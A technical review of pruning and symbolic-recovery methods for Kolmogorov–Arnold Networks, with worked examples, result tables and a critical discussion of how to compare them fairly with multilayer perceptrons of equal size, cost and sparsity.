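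The penalty is the expected number of open gates. At these settings, a gate is at least partly open with probability $p=\sigma(\alpha+1.6)$, which falls smoothly from 0.83 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.08 at $\alpha=-4$. After training, Bagrow and Bongard keep the edges with $p$ above ½ and delete the others. Unlike the standard threshold of 0.01, this one applies to a probability rather than the size of a curve, so rescaling the values inside the network does not affect it.

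### A price for every part

To decide how many edges are worth keeping, Bagrow and Bongard use the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the model itself and the errors it leaves. They minimise

$$\text{mean squared error}+\beta\,\frac{\ln n}{n}\,C$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, $C$ is the expected number of open parts and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $n=1000$ and $\beta=1$, an extra edge pays for itself only if it lowers the mean squared error by more than 0.0069.

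The method allows a different penalty weight for each node and edge, but the experiments use a weight of 1 for all of them. The right $\beta$ also depends on the units of the data. Measuring the output in units a tenth as large multiplies the squared error by 100 and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the same $\beta$ would prune far less.

### Choosing the depth

Closing gates can remove edges from a layer, but not the layer itself. The signal must still pass through any surplus layer, so a function that belongs on one edge can end up split across several. Bagrow and Bongard trained a [2,2,1,1] network, which has one layer too many, on $\sin(x+y^2)$. With edge gates alone, the first layer learned $x$ and $y^2$, but the remaining two layers each learned part of the sine.

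They tried two ways of letting the network skip layers. Forward connections give each layer the original inputs and the outputs of all earlier layers, so a useful early result can go straight to the output. These connections also add many edges, which the gates then have to remove.

The other way uses multi-exit KANs, which Bagrow and Bongard introduced in an earlier paper. Every layer has its own output, or exit, and training minimises a weighted sum of the errors at all of them. The newer version also learns a probability for each exit. All exits contribute early in training, but by the end only one is used, so the layers after it are unnecessary. The penalty weights each layer's open edges by the probability that the layer is used. Suppose three exits have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the two internal layers have ten open edges each. Exits two and three need the first internal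 layer, so its edges add 5 to the penalty. Only exit three needs the second, so its edges add 2.

Bagrow and Bongard tested every combination of edge gates, forward connections and exits, with ten seeds each, on ten short formulas from the Nguyen benchmark, two chaotic systems and two sets of real measurements. The table shows a combined score for accuracy, number of edges and depth. The best combination on each task scores 1.

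| Version | Nguyen formulas | Concrete strength | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gates only | 0.106 | 0.134 | 0.124 |
| Exits only | 0.999 | 0.396 | 0.718 |
| Edge gates and forward connections | 0.993 | 0.935 | 0.925 |
| Edge gates and exits | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| All three | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Edge gates alone scored very low partly because a third of the score covers depth, which gates cannot reduce. But networks with only edge gates also predicted less accurately than an ordinary KAN on all ten Nguyen formulas. Adding either method of skipping layers generally made the networks smaller and more accurate than the ordinary KAN.

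On the Ikeda map, a chaotic system from optics, networks with edge gates and exits used 16 edges instead of 48 without losing accuracy. On the concrete data, the version with all three mechanisms used 64 edges instead of 351 and had an error of 4.87 megapascals, compared with 4.91. On a model of three interacting species, the smaller networks were less accurate, sometimes much less.

These are good results for compression, but 64 splines are not a symbolic formula, and Bagrow and Bongard leave symbolic regression to future work. The ordinary KAN in the comparison was not pruned, so the experiments do not show how much better the gates are than the standard penalty and threshold. The gates also require users to tune $\beta$, the shape, the learning rate and the starting values, and the results can depend on the seed.

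### Named functions and splines behind separate gates

*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, by the same two researchers, represents each edge function as a sum of candidate terms, each with its own gate. The terms are named functions such as $x^2$ and $\log x$, sines and cosines of fixed frequencies, sometimes polynomials, and one complete spline. Training can keep one term, keep several, or close every gate, which deletes the edge. If none of the other terms is suitable, the spline can take over.

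The training objective is

$$\tfrac12\ln(\text{mean squared error})+\beta\,\frac{k\ln n}{2n}$$

where $k$ is the expected number of parameters in use. Because of the logarithm, only proportional changes in the error matter, so the units of the output no longer affect the balance. A named function costs one parameter and a spline costs 15. With the 659 training samples in the concrete experiment and $\beta=1$, a named function has to lower the squared error by about 1% to be worth keeping, and a spline by about 14%.

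The researchers tested the method on data on the noise of aircraft wing sections, the strength of concrete, the output of a power plant and the temperature at which materials become superconductors. The numbers below are medians over 30 networks per dataset.

| | Wing noise | Concrete | Power plant | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges at the start | 30 | 448 | 25 | 30 |
| Edges still active | 26 | 61 | 16 | 16 |
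| Active edges without a spline | 23 | 61 | 16 | 14 |
| Active edges with library functions only | 6 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| Test $R^2$ | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.937 | 0.682 |
| Test $R^2$ of an ordinary KAN | 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.932 | 0.696 |

Fewer than half of the active edges consist only of library functions. Most of the others also contain the fixed sines and cosines, which are explicit functions too, so the concrete and power-plant networks can be written out in full. The concrete formula would have about 75 terms, though, some nested inside others. Every wing-noise and superconductor network kept at least one spline, so none of them is a complete formula.

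The ordinary KANs were unpruned and trained without a sparsity penalty, so the difference in size overstates the method's advantage. A closer control kept the gates and the penalty but allowed only splines. On the concrete data, its typical error was 7.37 megapascals, compared with 5.27 for the full method and 4.90 for the ordinary KAN. Low-penalty named functions therefore help when the penalty is strong. But removing the spline option gave a slightly better $R^2$ (0.898) on the same data, so the spline fallback did not help there.

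The more symbolic networks sometimes made more plausible predictions than expected from their test errors. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages, but the ordinary KANs predicted a strength loss of more than 1 megapascal at some age for 63.5% of the recipes, compared with 8.8% for the softly symbolified networks. The stronger penalty may have contributed as much to this difference as the symbols did.

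Training took about 1.6 times as long as for an ordinary KAN, but the finished networks usually ran faster, by up to a factor of 30 on the concrete dataset.

### When every curve has a name and the formula is wrong

The researchers also introduced a measure called symbolic fidelity, the share of influential edges whose curves a short sum of named functions can match closely. On the concrete dataset, a single function could match 77.8% of those curves to within 1% of their standard deviation, compared with none in the typical ordinary KAN. The researchers acknowledge that the measure favours the new method, because its functions overlap with those available in training.

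A network can have high symbolic fidelity and still be inaccurate. The Nguyen formula $\sin(x^2)\cos(x)-1$ uses only functions in the library, and one of the tested network shapes had a multiplication node. With that shape, every influential curve in the typical softly symbolified network could be matched by a sum of at most two named functions, but the median test $R^2$ was only 0.80. The ordinary KAN had an $R^2$ of 1.0000, though most of its curves had no such match. When a network without a hidden layer was trained on $2\sin(x)\cos(y)$, all its gates closed. This left no influential edges, so its fidelity was 100% by definition.

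Fidelity can also be high when the library lacks the right function. The Nguyen set includes $\sqrt x$, which the researchers had left out of the library, but sums of other functions approximated it with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

The populations in the three-species model vary chaotically, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to different histories. The leading Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they separate, and its true value here is 0.0081. At $\beta=1$, the typical softly symbolified network had an exponent of about zero, so it had lost the chaos, even though each of its influential curves matched a single named function to within 10%. With a tenth of the penalty, the typical exponent was 0.0066, about the same as the ordinary KAN's, but some seeds still failed.

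The clearest success is $\sin(x)/x$, which the researchers fitted with two edges feeding a multiplication node. The data alone cannot determine the two factors, because any curve without zeros could be one of them if the other were adjusted to keep the product the same. An ordinary KAN learned two unrecognisable curves, while the new method found a sine and a reciprocal.

The researchers then removed $1/x$ from the library and tried five seeds. In three runs, one edge became a sine and the other edge's spline reproduced $1/x$ almost perfectly. Someone looking at that spline could have recognised the function and added it back to the library. In the other two runs, both edges kept splines with no simple form. A much stronger penalty closed those splines but ruined the fit.

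The explicit terms can also make training unstable, because functions such as $1/x$ grow without limit and logarithms need positive inputs. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* mentions Projective KAN, a related method that keeps the splines and adds a penalty to draw them towards simple symbolic forms.

### One function at each node

*Symbolic-KAN* goes further and requires every node to end up with a single named function. Each node forms a weighted sum of its inputs, $s=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+b$, and then computes

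$$A\,f(\gamma s+\delta)+B$$

where $f$ comes from a library and the other letters are trainable constants. This is closer to an MLP whose nodes can choose their own nonlinear functions than to a KAN with a separate curve on each connection.

Each candidate edge starts as a mixture of all the functions in the library, as in the gated selection of Sovrano and colleagues. The functions' shares come from trainable scores divided by a temperature, with random noise added. Without the noise, two functions with scores of 1 and 0 have shares of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature during training therefore shifts nearly all of the mixture to one function.

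The loss includes an entropy penalty like the one in gated selection and a term that discourages a node's candidate edges from all choosing the same function. An optional penalty removes whole nodes. After this first stage, the software fixes the leading function on each edge, keeps one edge per node, and retrains the remaining constants, with no need for separate symbol fitting.

The method predicted well on differential equations. One test used 100 measurements to find both the solution of a reaction–diffusion equation and an unknown constant in it. Over the wider of two ranges, the method's error was 0.9%, compared with about 21% for both a KAN built from Chebyshev polynomials and an MLP. It estimated the constant as 0.6985; the true value is 0.7.

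It did not find a readable formula for the solution, which was $\sin^3(6x)$. A standard identity gives

$$\sin^3(6x)=\tfrac34\sin(6x)-\tfrac14\sin(18x)$$

so two nodes in one layer would be enough. The trained network had 24 nodes in four layers, connected by more than 100 weights. Most of its functions were sines and cosines, which the researchers take as a sign that it had uncovered the right structure. A better description is that it had found a suitable family of functions, as someone might from a plot of the oscillating solution.

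The same is true of a test on Laplace's equation, whose solution was $\sin(\pi x)\sinh(\pi y)$. The network's error of 0.11% was lower than the MLP's 0.27%, but its 24 nodes included several unnecessary cosines and hyperbolic cosines. The optional penalty on nodes was off in both tests. With the penalty on, a network trained on the target $x^2$ kept one straight line and one square, which gave the only correct formula recovered in the reported tests.

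A further test on the Van der Pol oscillator recovered three constants accurately, including 0.0099 for a true value of 0.01. The researchers had supplied the form of the equation and the network learned the motion over time, so the result shows good parameter estimation rather than the discovery of a law.

*Symbolic-KAN* suggests using the selected functions as a starting library for other equation-finding programs. The results support that use better than reading a formula directly from the network. The method has many settings, including penalty weights and a temperature schedule. For differential equations, the researchers also had to train the gates more slowly than the rest of the network to avoid selecting functions too early.

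### Shapley values as pruning scores

Pruning by size depends on the data the user passes through the network. Suppose the outgoing curves of two hidden nodes are $x+1$ and $1-x$. Over inputs from −1 to 0, their average sizes are 0.5 and 1.5, so the second node looks more important. Over inputs from 0 to 1, the order reverses, although the network is the same.

In *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a different score for pruning a trained KAN, based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the nodes in a layer, and the winnings are the network's average output when only some of those nodes are present. A node's score is the average change in that output when the node is added, taken over every possible order of adding the nodes.

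For example, suppose two nodes contribute 1 and 2 to a sum that the next layer squares. Together they produce 9. The node contributing 1 raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 9 − 4 = 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The other node raises the output by 4 or 8, so its value is 6.

Fan and colleagues trained networks on four of the small tasks from the original KAN paper, with inputs from −1 to 1. They then scored the five hidden nodes on the full range and on each half of it. These are the scores for the two leading nodes on the product task:

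| Data for scoring | Standard scores | Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.19 and 0.45 | 0.27 and 0.49 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.56 and 0.28 | 0.21 and 0.55 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.48 and 0.34 | 0.23 and 0.55 |

Changing the range reverses the order of the two nodes under the standard scores but not under the Shapley scores. The Shapley scores were generally steadier on the other tasks too, but some varied. On the phase-transition task, the leading node's Shapley score ranged from 0.45 to 0.62.

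The title calls the score "shift-invariant", but the definition does not guarantee this. In a network with one hidden layer, like those in these tests, the outputs of the hidden nodes add up, so each node's Shapley value is the average of its outgoing curve. For the curves $x+1$ and $1-x$, this gives 0.5 and 1.5 on one half of the range and 1.5 and 0.5 on the other, the same reversal as before.

The new score also does not remove the effect of moving a constant from one edge to another. Replacing $x+1$ and $1-x$ with $x$ and $2-x$ leaves the output unchanged, but over inputs from −1 to 1, the average sizes change from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 2, and the Shapley values change from 1 and 1 to 0 and 2. A node whose curve averages zero would score zero and be pruned first, even if the curve were a large sine wave necessary for the prediction. The standard deviation used in *KAN 2.0* ignores added constants,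 so it handles this particular problem better.

Shapley scores improved prediction modestly. After pruning the same number of nodes and retraining, the error on the product task was 0.00031 with Shapley scores and 0.00055 with standard ones. On $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, the errors were 0.612 and 0.619. Both errors are very large for a function that one hidden node can represent exactly, so the choice of which nodes to prune was probably not the main problem.

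Fan and colleagues ran single trials of symbol fitting with the scoring data limited to half the range. Shapley pruning led to the correct product plus a small constant, while standard pruning led to a meaningless formula. Only Shapley pruning gave the right functions on the phase-transition task. Both methods kept the same node on the other two tasks. Fan and colleagues used their advance knowledge of the correct structures to decide how many nodes to keep, and they could not repeat these partly manual trials many times.

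Exact Shapley values require one evaluation for every subset of nodes: 32 for five nodes and more than a million for 20. For layers of eight or more nodes, Fan and colleagues instead average over a random sample of node orderings. Scoring the nodes on data that cover the whole training range is a simpler precaution and takes no extra work.

### What each method improves

| Method | Sparsity | Accuracy | Exact recovery | Stability |
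|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gates with exits or forward connections | Many fewer edges, often fewer layers | Usually similar or better | Not tested | Sensitive to seeds and starting values |
| Softly symbolified KANs | Fewer edges and simpler terms | Slightly better or worse on real data | Correct factors for $\sin(x)/x$, no overall count | Varies by seed on harder targets |
| *Symbolic-KAN* | One function per node, but many nodes | Better than the comparison networks on most equations | Only $x^2$ | Similar errors across several network sizes |
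| Shapley scores | Same number of nodes as standard pruning | Slightly better | Better on two of four tasks, in single trials | Steadier rankings, without a guarantee |

The evidence is strongest for sparsity and weakest for exact recovery of formulas. None of these studies measures how often a method finds the right formula across many seeds and compares that rate with a well-tuned standard procedure's. Choosing symbols during training can worsen results, as gated selection did on some equations, possibly because it discarded good functions too soon.

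Bagrow and Bongard's methods both guard against this. One trains the main layers before switching on the edge gates. The other, softly symbolified networks, leaves the penalty off for the first 500 of 5,000 passes through the data. Running gated selection on the same ten equations with and without such a warm-up period would show whether it solves the problem.

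## Comparisons with multilayer perceptrons of equal size, cost and sparsity

Most experiments on sparsity compare one kind of KAN with another, so they do not show whether an MLP of the same size would predict as well or be as easy to read after pruning. Many studies compare the predictions of KANs and MLPs, but their results depend heavily on what the researchers hold equal. Hardly any compare how readable the two networks are after pruning.

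### What "equal" can mean

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, worked out formulas for the size and cost of both networks. A KAN layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs, $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, grid size $G$ and splines of degree $k$ has

$$n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}(G+k+3)+n_{\text{out}}$$

parameters, while an MLP layer has $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}+n_{\text{out}}$. With $G=5$ and cubic splines, each KAN edge therefore counts as 11 parameters and each MLP connection as one. (Eight spline coefficients and two scale factors make ten, so the formula may count one too many.)

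Cost is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications, needed to process one input. Leaving aside the fixed nonlinear functions, a KAN layer takes

$$n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}\big[9k(G+1.5k)+2G-2.5k+3\big]$$

operations and an MLP layer takes $2n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}$. At the same settings the bracket comes to 262, so one KAN edge costs as much as 131 MLP connections. The smallest KAN that can represent $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ then has three quite different "equals":

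| Network | Connections | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN [2,1,1] | 3 | 35 | 786 |
| MLP [2,1,1], same connections | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| MLP [2,8,1], similar parameters | 24 | 33 | 48 |
| MLP [2,131,1], same FLOPs | 393 | 525 | 786 |

The MLP with one hidden node cannot fit this function, because such a network's output is constant along parallel straight lines, but the MLP with 131 hidden nodes has ample capacity to approximate it. Whether the KAN or the MLP performs better can therefore depend largely on which property is matched.

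The FLOP formula describes the original software, which calculates every bump of a spline recursively, although at most four cubic bumps are above zero at any point. Better code can be much faster, so equal FLOPs by this formula do not mean equal running time. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) instead counts the resources a chip would need, using typical settings not tuned to any task. Other studies hold performance fixed and compare sizes. *Common-Loss Parameter-Efficiency Analysis of MLP and KAN Neural Receivers for Digital Communications* (2026) found that a compact KAN decoded signals with nearly the same error rate as the chosen MLP, using far fewer parameters. Like the comparison on knots, this result gives little evidence of how small an MLP could be and still perform as well.

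Which network does better can also depend on whether the two are trained for the same number of steps or the same amount of time. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues solved the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate. After the same number of steps, the KAN's error was 0.0034 and the MLP's was 0.15, but the KAN had trained for 2,801 seconds and the MLP for 478. When they trained the MLP for ten times as many steps, which took 4,766 seconds, its error fell to 0.00039, about a ninth of the KAN's.

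### Rewriting a KAN as an MLP

An MLP layer sums its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the total, while a KAN layer applies nonlinear functions and then sums the results. This difference in order matters less than it seems when layers are stacked. Yu and colleagues describe a KAN layer as an ordinary fully connected layer that applies its nonlinear function first, except that the function is learned and differs from one connection to the next.

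Southworth, Actor and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*, made the connection exact. Their building block is the ReLU function, a common choice in MLPs, which is zero for negative inputs and equal to its input otherwise. Shifted copies of this ramp add up to a bump. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, falls back to 0 at $x=2$ and stays there (at $x=3$ it is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0). A cubic bump works the same way, with five cubed ramps weighted 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1 and the total divided by 6. Any spline that is a weighted sum of eight bumps is therefore also a weighted sum of eight cubed ramps, and the conversion loses nothing in either direction.

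In the rewritten network, each input feeds eight ramp nodes at fixed positions, and each output is a weighted sum of the ramp nodes. All the edges that leave an input share its ramp nodes. Each KAN edge becomes eight ordinary weights. The [2,1,1] KAN's three splines become 24 weights, which happens to be the number of connections in the MLP with eight hidden nodes.

The proof covers only the spline part of an edge. As *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* points out, the SiLU term is not made of polynomial pieces, so cubed ramps cannot reproduce it exactly. Adding one SiLU node per input would fix this. The opposite conversion is simpler. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) turns any MLP into a KAN by making the first edges straight lines and having each later edge apply the MLP's nonlinear function and multiply the result by a weight.

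Networks that can compute the same functions may still train differently. Changing a ramp's weight alters the curve everywhere to the right of where the ramp starts, while changing a bump's coefficient alters it only locally. Southworth and colleagues showed that gradient descent on the ramp weights favours smooth curves and is slow to learn fine detail. With ten grid points, it favours the smoothest patterns over the most jagged by a factor of more than a hundred for the simplest splines and about a million for splines made of parabolas. Their method of training on a coarse grid and then on finer ones greatly improved KANs but did almost nothing for the equivalent MLPs.

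Pruning a KAN edge removes all eight of its weights at once. Ordinary pruning of the equivalent MLP might remove only five of the eight and leave a lumpy curve that a reader would not recognise. The two networks would be equally sparse by weight count, but the KAN would be easier to read. This advantage comes from how the KAN groups its weights, and an MLP user could adopt the same grouping.

*DualFlexKAN* (2026) describes a family of networks that learn one curve for each connection, each node or each layer. If each curve has $m$ coefficients and acts on a layer's inputs, these options need $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}m$, $n_{\text{in}}m$ and $m$ coefficients per layer, respectively. Sharing curves saves parameters, but according to the paper, each connection's function can then no longer be inspected separately.

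Moving a pruned KAN's functions from edges to nodes sometimes loses nothing. In the pruned network for $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, each input and the hidden node have only one outgoing edge, so it makes no difference whether the sine belongs to the edge or to the node $x$. For the product $xy$, whether anything is lost depends on how the product is written. The version $\tfrac12[(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)]$ sends $x$ to one hidden node as a straight line and to the other as a parabola, so the two edges from $x$ need separate curves. The version $\tfrac14[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2]$ needs only weights in the first layer and a square at each hidden node, which makes it an MLP with an unusual activation function.

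### Yu and colleagues' matched comparison

In 2024 Yu and colleagues used their formulas to compare KANs and MLPs across five kinds of task. For the task they call symbolic formula representation, they fitted the networks to eight functions from the original KAN paper's section on special functions, such as Bessel functions, but did not extract any formulas. The KANs had up to four hidden layers of 5 nodes, and the MLPs had up to four hidden layers of 5, 50 or 100 nodes.

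With equal numbers of parameters, the KANs had lower error than the MLPs on seven of the eight functions. With equal FLOPs, the KANs had lower error on two functions, the MLPs had lower error on one, and the errors were about the same on the other five.

Yu and colleagues then used B-splines as the MLPs' activation functions, and these networks matched or beat the KANs on all eight functions. This suggests that flexible, smooth curves help with such functions, and that whether they sit on edges or nodes matters less. Nobody pruned either network, so it is unclear from this experiment whether a spline MLP would be as easy to prune and read as a KAN.

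On other tasks, ordinary MLPs generally did better than KANs. They led on six of eight standard machine-learning datasets, tied on one and lost on one. They also led on all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of two text datasets. On the other text dataset, KANs seemed ahead at equal parameter counts and MLPs at equal FLOPs. Using splines in MLPs helped little on images.

All these figures somewhat overstate both networks' performance, because Yu and colleagues recorded the best test score at any point in training and then plotted the best result across settings for each size. The overstatement is greater for the network with more attempts. If Yu and colleagues ran every combination they list, the KANs had twice as many settings as the MLPs in the function-fitting test and twelve times as many on the machine-learning datasets. This makes the MLPs' lead on those datasets more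 convincing and the KANs' seven wins slightly less convincing.

Liu and colleagues trained KANs and MLPs on the common example $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, varying depth, width and learning rate. With the Adam training method and equal numbers of steps, the best KAN had a test loss of 0.0001 with roughly 3,000 parameters, and the best MLP had a loss of 0.0008 with roughly 20,000. This is a strong result for KANs on the kind of function they suit best, but it depended on choosing the right depth. The best KAN with four layers of edges, where two are enough, had a loss of 0.0025, about three times that of the best MLP. The search did not vary the MLP's nonlinear function, which later turned out to matter a great deal.

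*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks: A Critical Assessment of Claims, Performance, and Practical Viability* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review, reached much the same conclusion as Yu and colleagues, that KANs have an advantage only in symbolic regression. It reports slowdowns of 1.36 to 100 times relative to MLPs.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* compared a KAN with an MLP at predicting air pressure on a wing section, using 98 airflow simulations. The tuned KAN had 6,875 parameters, and the MLP, whose settings came from an earlier study, had 725,249. The MLP was slightly better on the test data, with a mean squared error of 0.00097 against 0.0012.

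The researchers then shrank the MLP to about the KAN's size. The small MLPs performed similarly to the KAN, though typically a bit worse. But the researchers measured this on the validation data, which they had also used to choose the best KAN from hundreds of settings. That choice had already inflated the KAN's validation score in the comparison with the large MLP, which the KAN beat on the validation data but lost to on the test data. The small MLPs' slight disadvantage could easily have the same cause.

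Tuning the KAN was also hard work. Of 2,472 randomly chosen settings, only 312 led to a network that trained successfully.

Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, trained a KAN and a multilayer perceptron on twelve tabular classification datasets without tuning either. The KAN was more accurate on nine of them, and its average accuracy over all twelve was 1.8 percentage points higher. On most datasets both networks had two hidden layers of 16 nodes, but by the paper's own counts the KAN had about 16 times as many parameters. The researchers nevertheless describe the two set-ups as equivalent in parameter complexity.

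The factor of 16 may be inflated. On one dataset, the KAN's 7,012 parameters work out to 17.5 per edge, whereas Yu and colleagues' formula gives 11. This is probably because the software also counts fixed grid points and constants reserved for symbol fitting. By the formula, the KAN would still be ten times as large as the MLP.

The MLPs were also handicapped by dropout, which switched off a random fifth of their hidden nodes at each training step. Dropout prevents overfitting in large networks but can hold back a network this small. The KANs were trained without it. The reported p-value of 0.001 also overstates the evidence, since it is consistent with a test that treated the five runs on each dataset as independent. If the two networks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time.

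**Skyrmions.** The most careful of the three comparisons comes from physics. A skyrmion is a stable twist in a field, which physicists use to model atomic nuclei. Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara (2026), in *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark*, trained networks to represent the field with the lowest possible energy. A lower energy means a better solution, and researchers can check a solution against exact physical laws without knowing the answer.

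The lowest energy in the study for the skyrmion with two units of charge was 2.35697. The table shows how far above this value each network's final energy was on average, in millionths. Tanh and GELU are two options for the MLP's nonlinear function; GELU is a smooth ramp much like SiLU.

| Condition | KAN | MLP with tanh | MLP with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same learning rate, best shape | 83 | 969 | 227 |
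| Learning rate tuned for each | 27 | 457 | 78 |
| 30 seconds of training | 249 | 841 | 150 |
| 120 seconds of training | 58 | 143 | 19 |

With the default tanh, the MLP looks far worse than the KAN. Replacing tanh with GELU removes more than four-fifths of the gap in the first row, and tuning the learning rate reduces the remaining gap to about 0.00005. After 30 seconds of training, the GELU network does better than the KAN. After 120 seconds, the difference is too small to be meaningful given the variation between seeds.

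The two networks have different numbers of parameters in every one of these rows. In the first row, both have four hidden layers of 64 nodes, which gives the KAN nearly nine times as many parameters. In the other rows, the KAN has 1.6 times as many. Hashimoto and colleagues compared KANs with GELU networks over a wide range of sizes and found that KANs reached the same energy with fewer parameters only between about 400 and 10,000 parameters.

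A harder test started from randomly placed lumps. At about 8,000 parameters and equal numbers of training steps, the KAN found the three-unit skyrmion in 19 of 20 runs and the MLP in 13. At about 13,000 parameters, the KAN succeeded in 17 runs and the MLP in 16. With equal training time, the MLP again did better. In the 660 seconds that the smaller KAN needed for its full training, the larger MLP found the four-unit skyrmion in all 20 runs and the KAN in 11. The KAN runs already used a program 3 to 24 times faster than pykan.

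Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that KANs are the safer choice for someone who will not tune the settings. They also note that their problem cannot test interpretability, because no skyrmion in their model has a known formula.

### Has anyone pruned both?

No study appears to have pruned a KAN and an MLP to the same size and then compared how readable they are or how often each yields the correct formula.

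*DualFlexKAN* comes closest to a matched comparison. It trained MLPs, standard KANs and its own design on physics formulas and real datasets, then removed the smallest parameters and recorded how few each network needed to keep 90% of its original test accuracy. The median was 6,721 parameters for MLPs, 281 for standard KANs and 93 for the paper's own design.

The gap between MLPs and KANs is large but hard to interpret. The target was relative to each network's own initial accuracy, so less accurate networks had easier targets, and MLPs were often the most accurate on the real datasets. Small parameters can also be important, and better methods of pruning MLPs retrain the network between rounds. Finally, 281 spline coefficients would be enough for only about 35 complete cubic edges with $G=5$, but they could be spread over more edges that are incomplete, so the number of coefficients does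 not show how many curves a reader would have to interpret.

The KAN baseline also seems to have been weak in places. On $\sin(2x)\cos(2y)$ the standard KAN had a mean squared error of 0.25, which over whole periods is the error of always predicting the average. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty KANs have with products. But the function equals $\tfrac12\sin(2x+2y)+\tfrac12\sin(2x-2y)$, which a [2,2,1] KAN can represent exactly with linear functions and sines. The standard KAN therefore failed because it was poorly trained or too small.

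The same study also compared the new design with a standard KAN, but not with the MLP, on recovering $2x^2-x+0.5$ from noisy data.

Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert introduced equation learners in 2016, eight years before KANs. An equation learner is an MLP in which different nodes apply different familiar functions, such as sine, cosine or the identity, and some nodes multiply two sums together. Training begins without a penalty so that the network can find a good fit. An L1 penalty then pushes many of the weights towards zero. Finally, the method fixes the tiny weights at zero and drops the penalty so that the others can recover their proper values.

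The surviving network is already a formula, so no one has to match curves to symbols afterwards. For $\sin(\pi x)+y^2$, one sine node would receive $x$ with a weight of $\pi$, one multiplication node would receive $y$ twice, and the output would add the two. In Martius and Lampert's tests outside the range of the training data, these networks did far better than ordinary MLPs when the available functions suited the problem. They did poorly on a cart with a pendulum, whose equations involve division, and a later version added division nodes.

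So a sparse network can be readable without any learned curves, but the user has to choose its functions before training, while a KAN can learn shapes the user did not specify. Equation learners are not clearly better at finding formulas either, since EQL ranked below KANs on GEOBENCH.

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well people can interpret sparse ordinary networks on a different problem, predicting computer code. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed every part of the network that the task did not need. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than its equivalent in a dense network with a similar overall loss, and for some tasks the researchers could explain it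 step by step.

The study shows that sparse training can make ordinary weights easier to follow, so a pruned KAN should be compared with a sparse MLP rather than a dense one. However, the study included no KANs, and explaining how a network matches quotation marks is different from recovering an equation. This kind of sparse training also takes far more computing than training dense networks of similar ability.

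### The case for separate curves

Liu and colleagues concede that an MLP has fewer parameters than a KAN of the same shape, but they argue that KANs usually need far fewer nodes, which saves parameters and makes them easier to interpret. A defender of KANs could still object to comparing the networks by parameter count, because the benefit is the one-variable curve itself, however many parameters it takes to store.

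The [2,1,1] KAN and the MLP with eight hidden nodes show what they mean. The MLP computes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8}v_j\tanh(a_jx+b_jy+c_j)+d$$

with 33 constants. Every hidden node mixes $x$ and $y$, so someone who wants to know what $y$ does has to consider all eight at once. The KAN has 35 parameters by Yu and colleagues' formula, but its reader has only three curves to look at, and the one for $y$ is a parabola. Fewer constants would not necessarily make the MLP clearer.

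This argument is good when the network is small and its target breaks down into a few one-variable steps. But it supports keeping the curves separate more than it supports KANs in particular, because one could train an MLP with a small group of nodes for each edge, add up each group's output and plot the same three curves. KAN software simply makes this convenient. A separate curve can still be misleading, as the parabolas in a network for $xy$ are.

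### What a fair test would hold fixed

An equal-sparsity test would need to compare the KAN with several kinds of network, including some that can express the target formula. An ordinary pruned MLP can hardly ever recover a formula exactly, because its nodes all apply the same function. Even if it fit a parabola perfectly, the resulting formula would be full of tanhs.

| Competitor | What pruning removes | Where the formula comes from |
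|---|---|---|
| KAN | Whole edges | Symbol fitting |
| MLP with a learned curve at each node | Single weights | Symbol fitting |
| Equation learner | Single weights | The nodes' own functions |
| Ordinary MLP | Single weights | Symbolic regression on its predictions |
| No network | Nothing | Symbolic regression on the data |

The last two rows matter because a program such as PySR might find the formula without a network, in which case the success could not be attributed to the KAN or to the networks it is compared with.

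All the methods compared should get the same data, function library and amount of computing for tuning, pruning and fitting symbols. Researchers should choose settings on validation data, use the test data only at the end, and prune each network by a method that suits it. A strong baseline for MLPs is iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a dense network, removes the smallest weights, retrains and repeats. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) compares this approach with a method that keeps the weights sparse throughout training and therefore needs much less memory.

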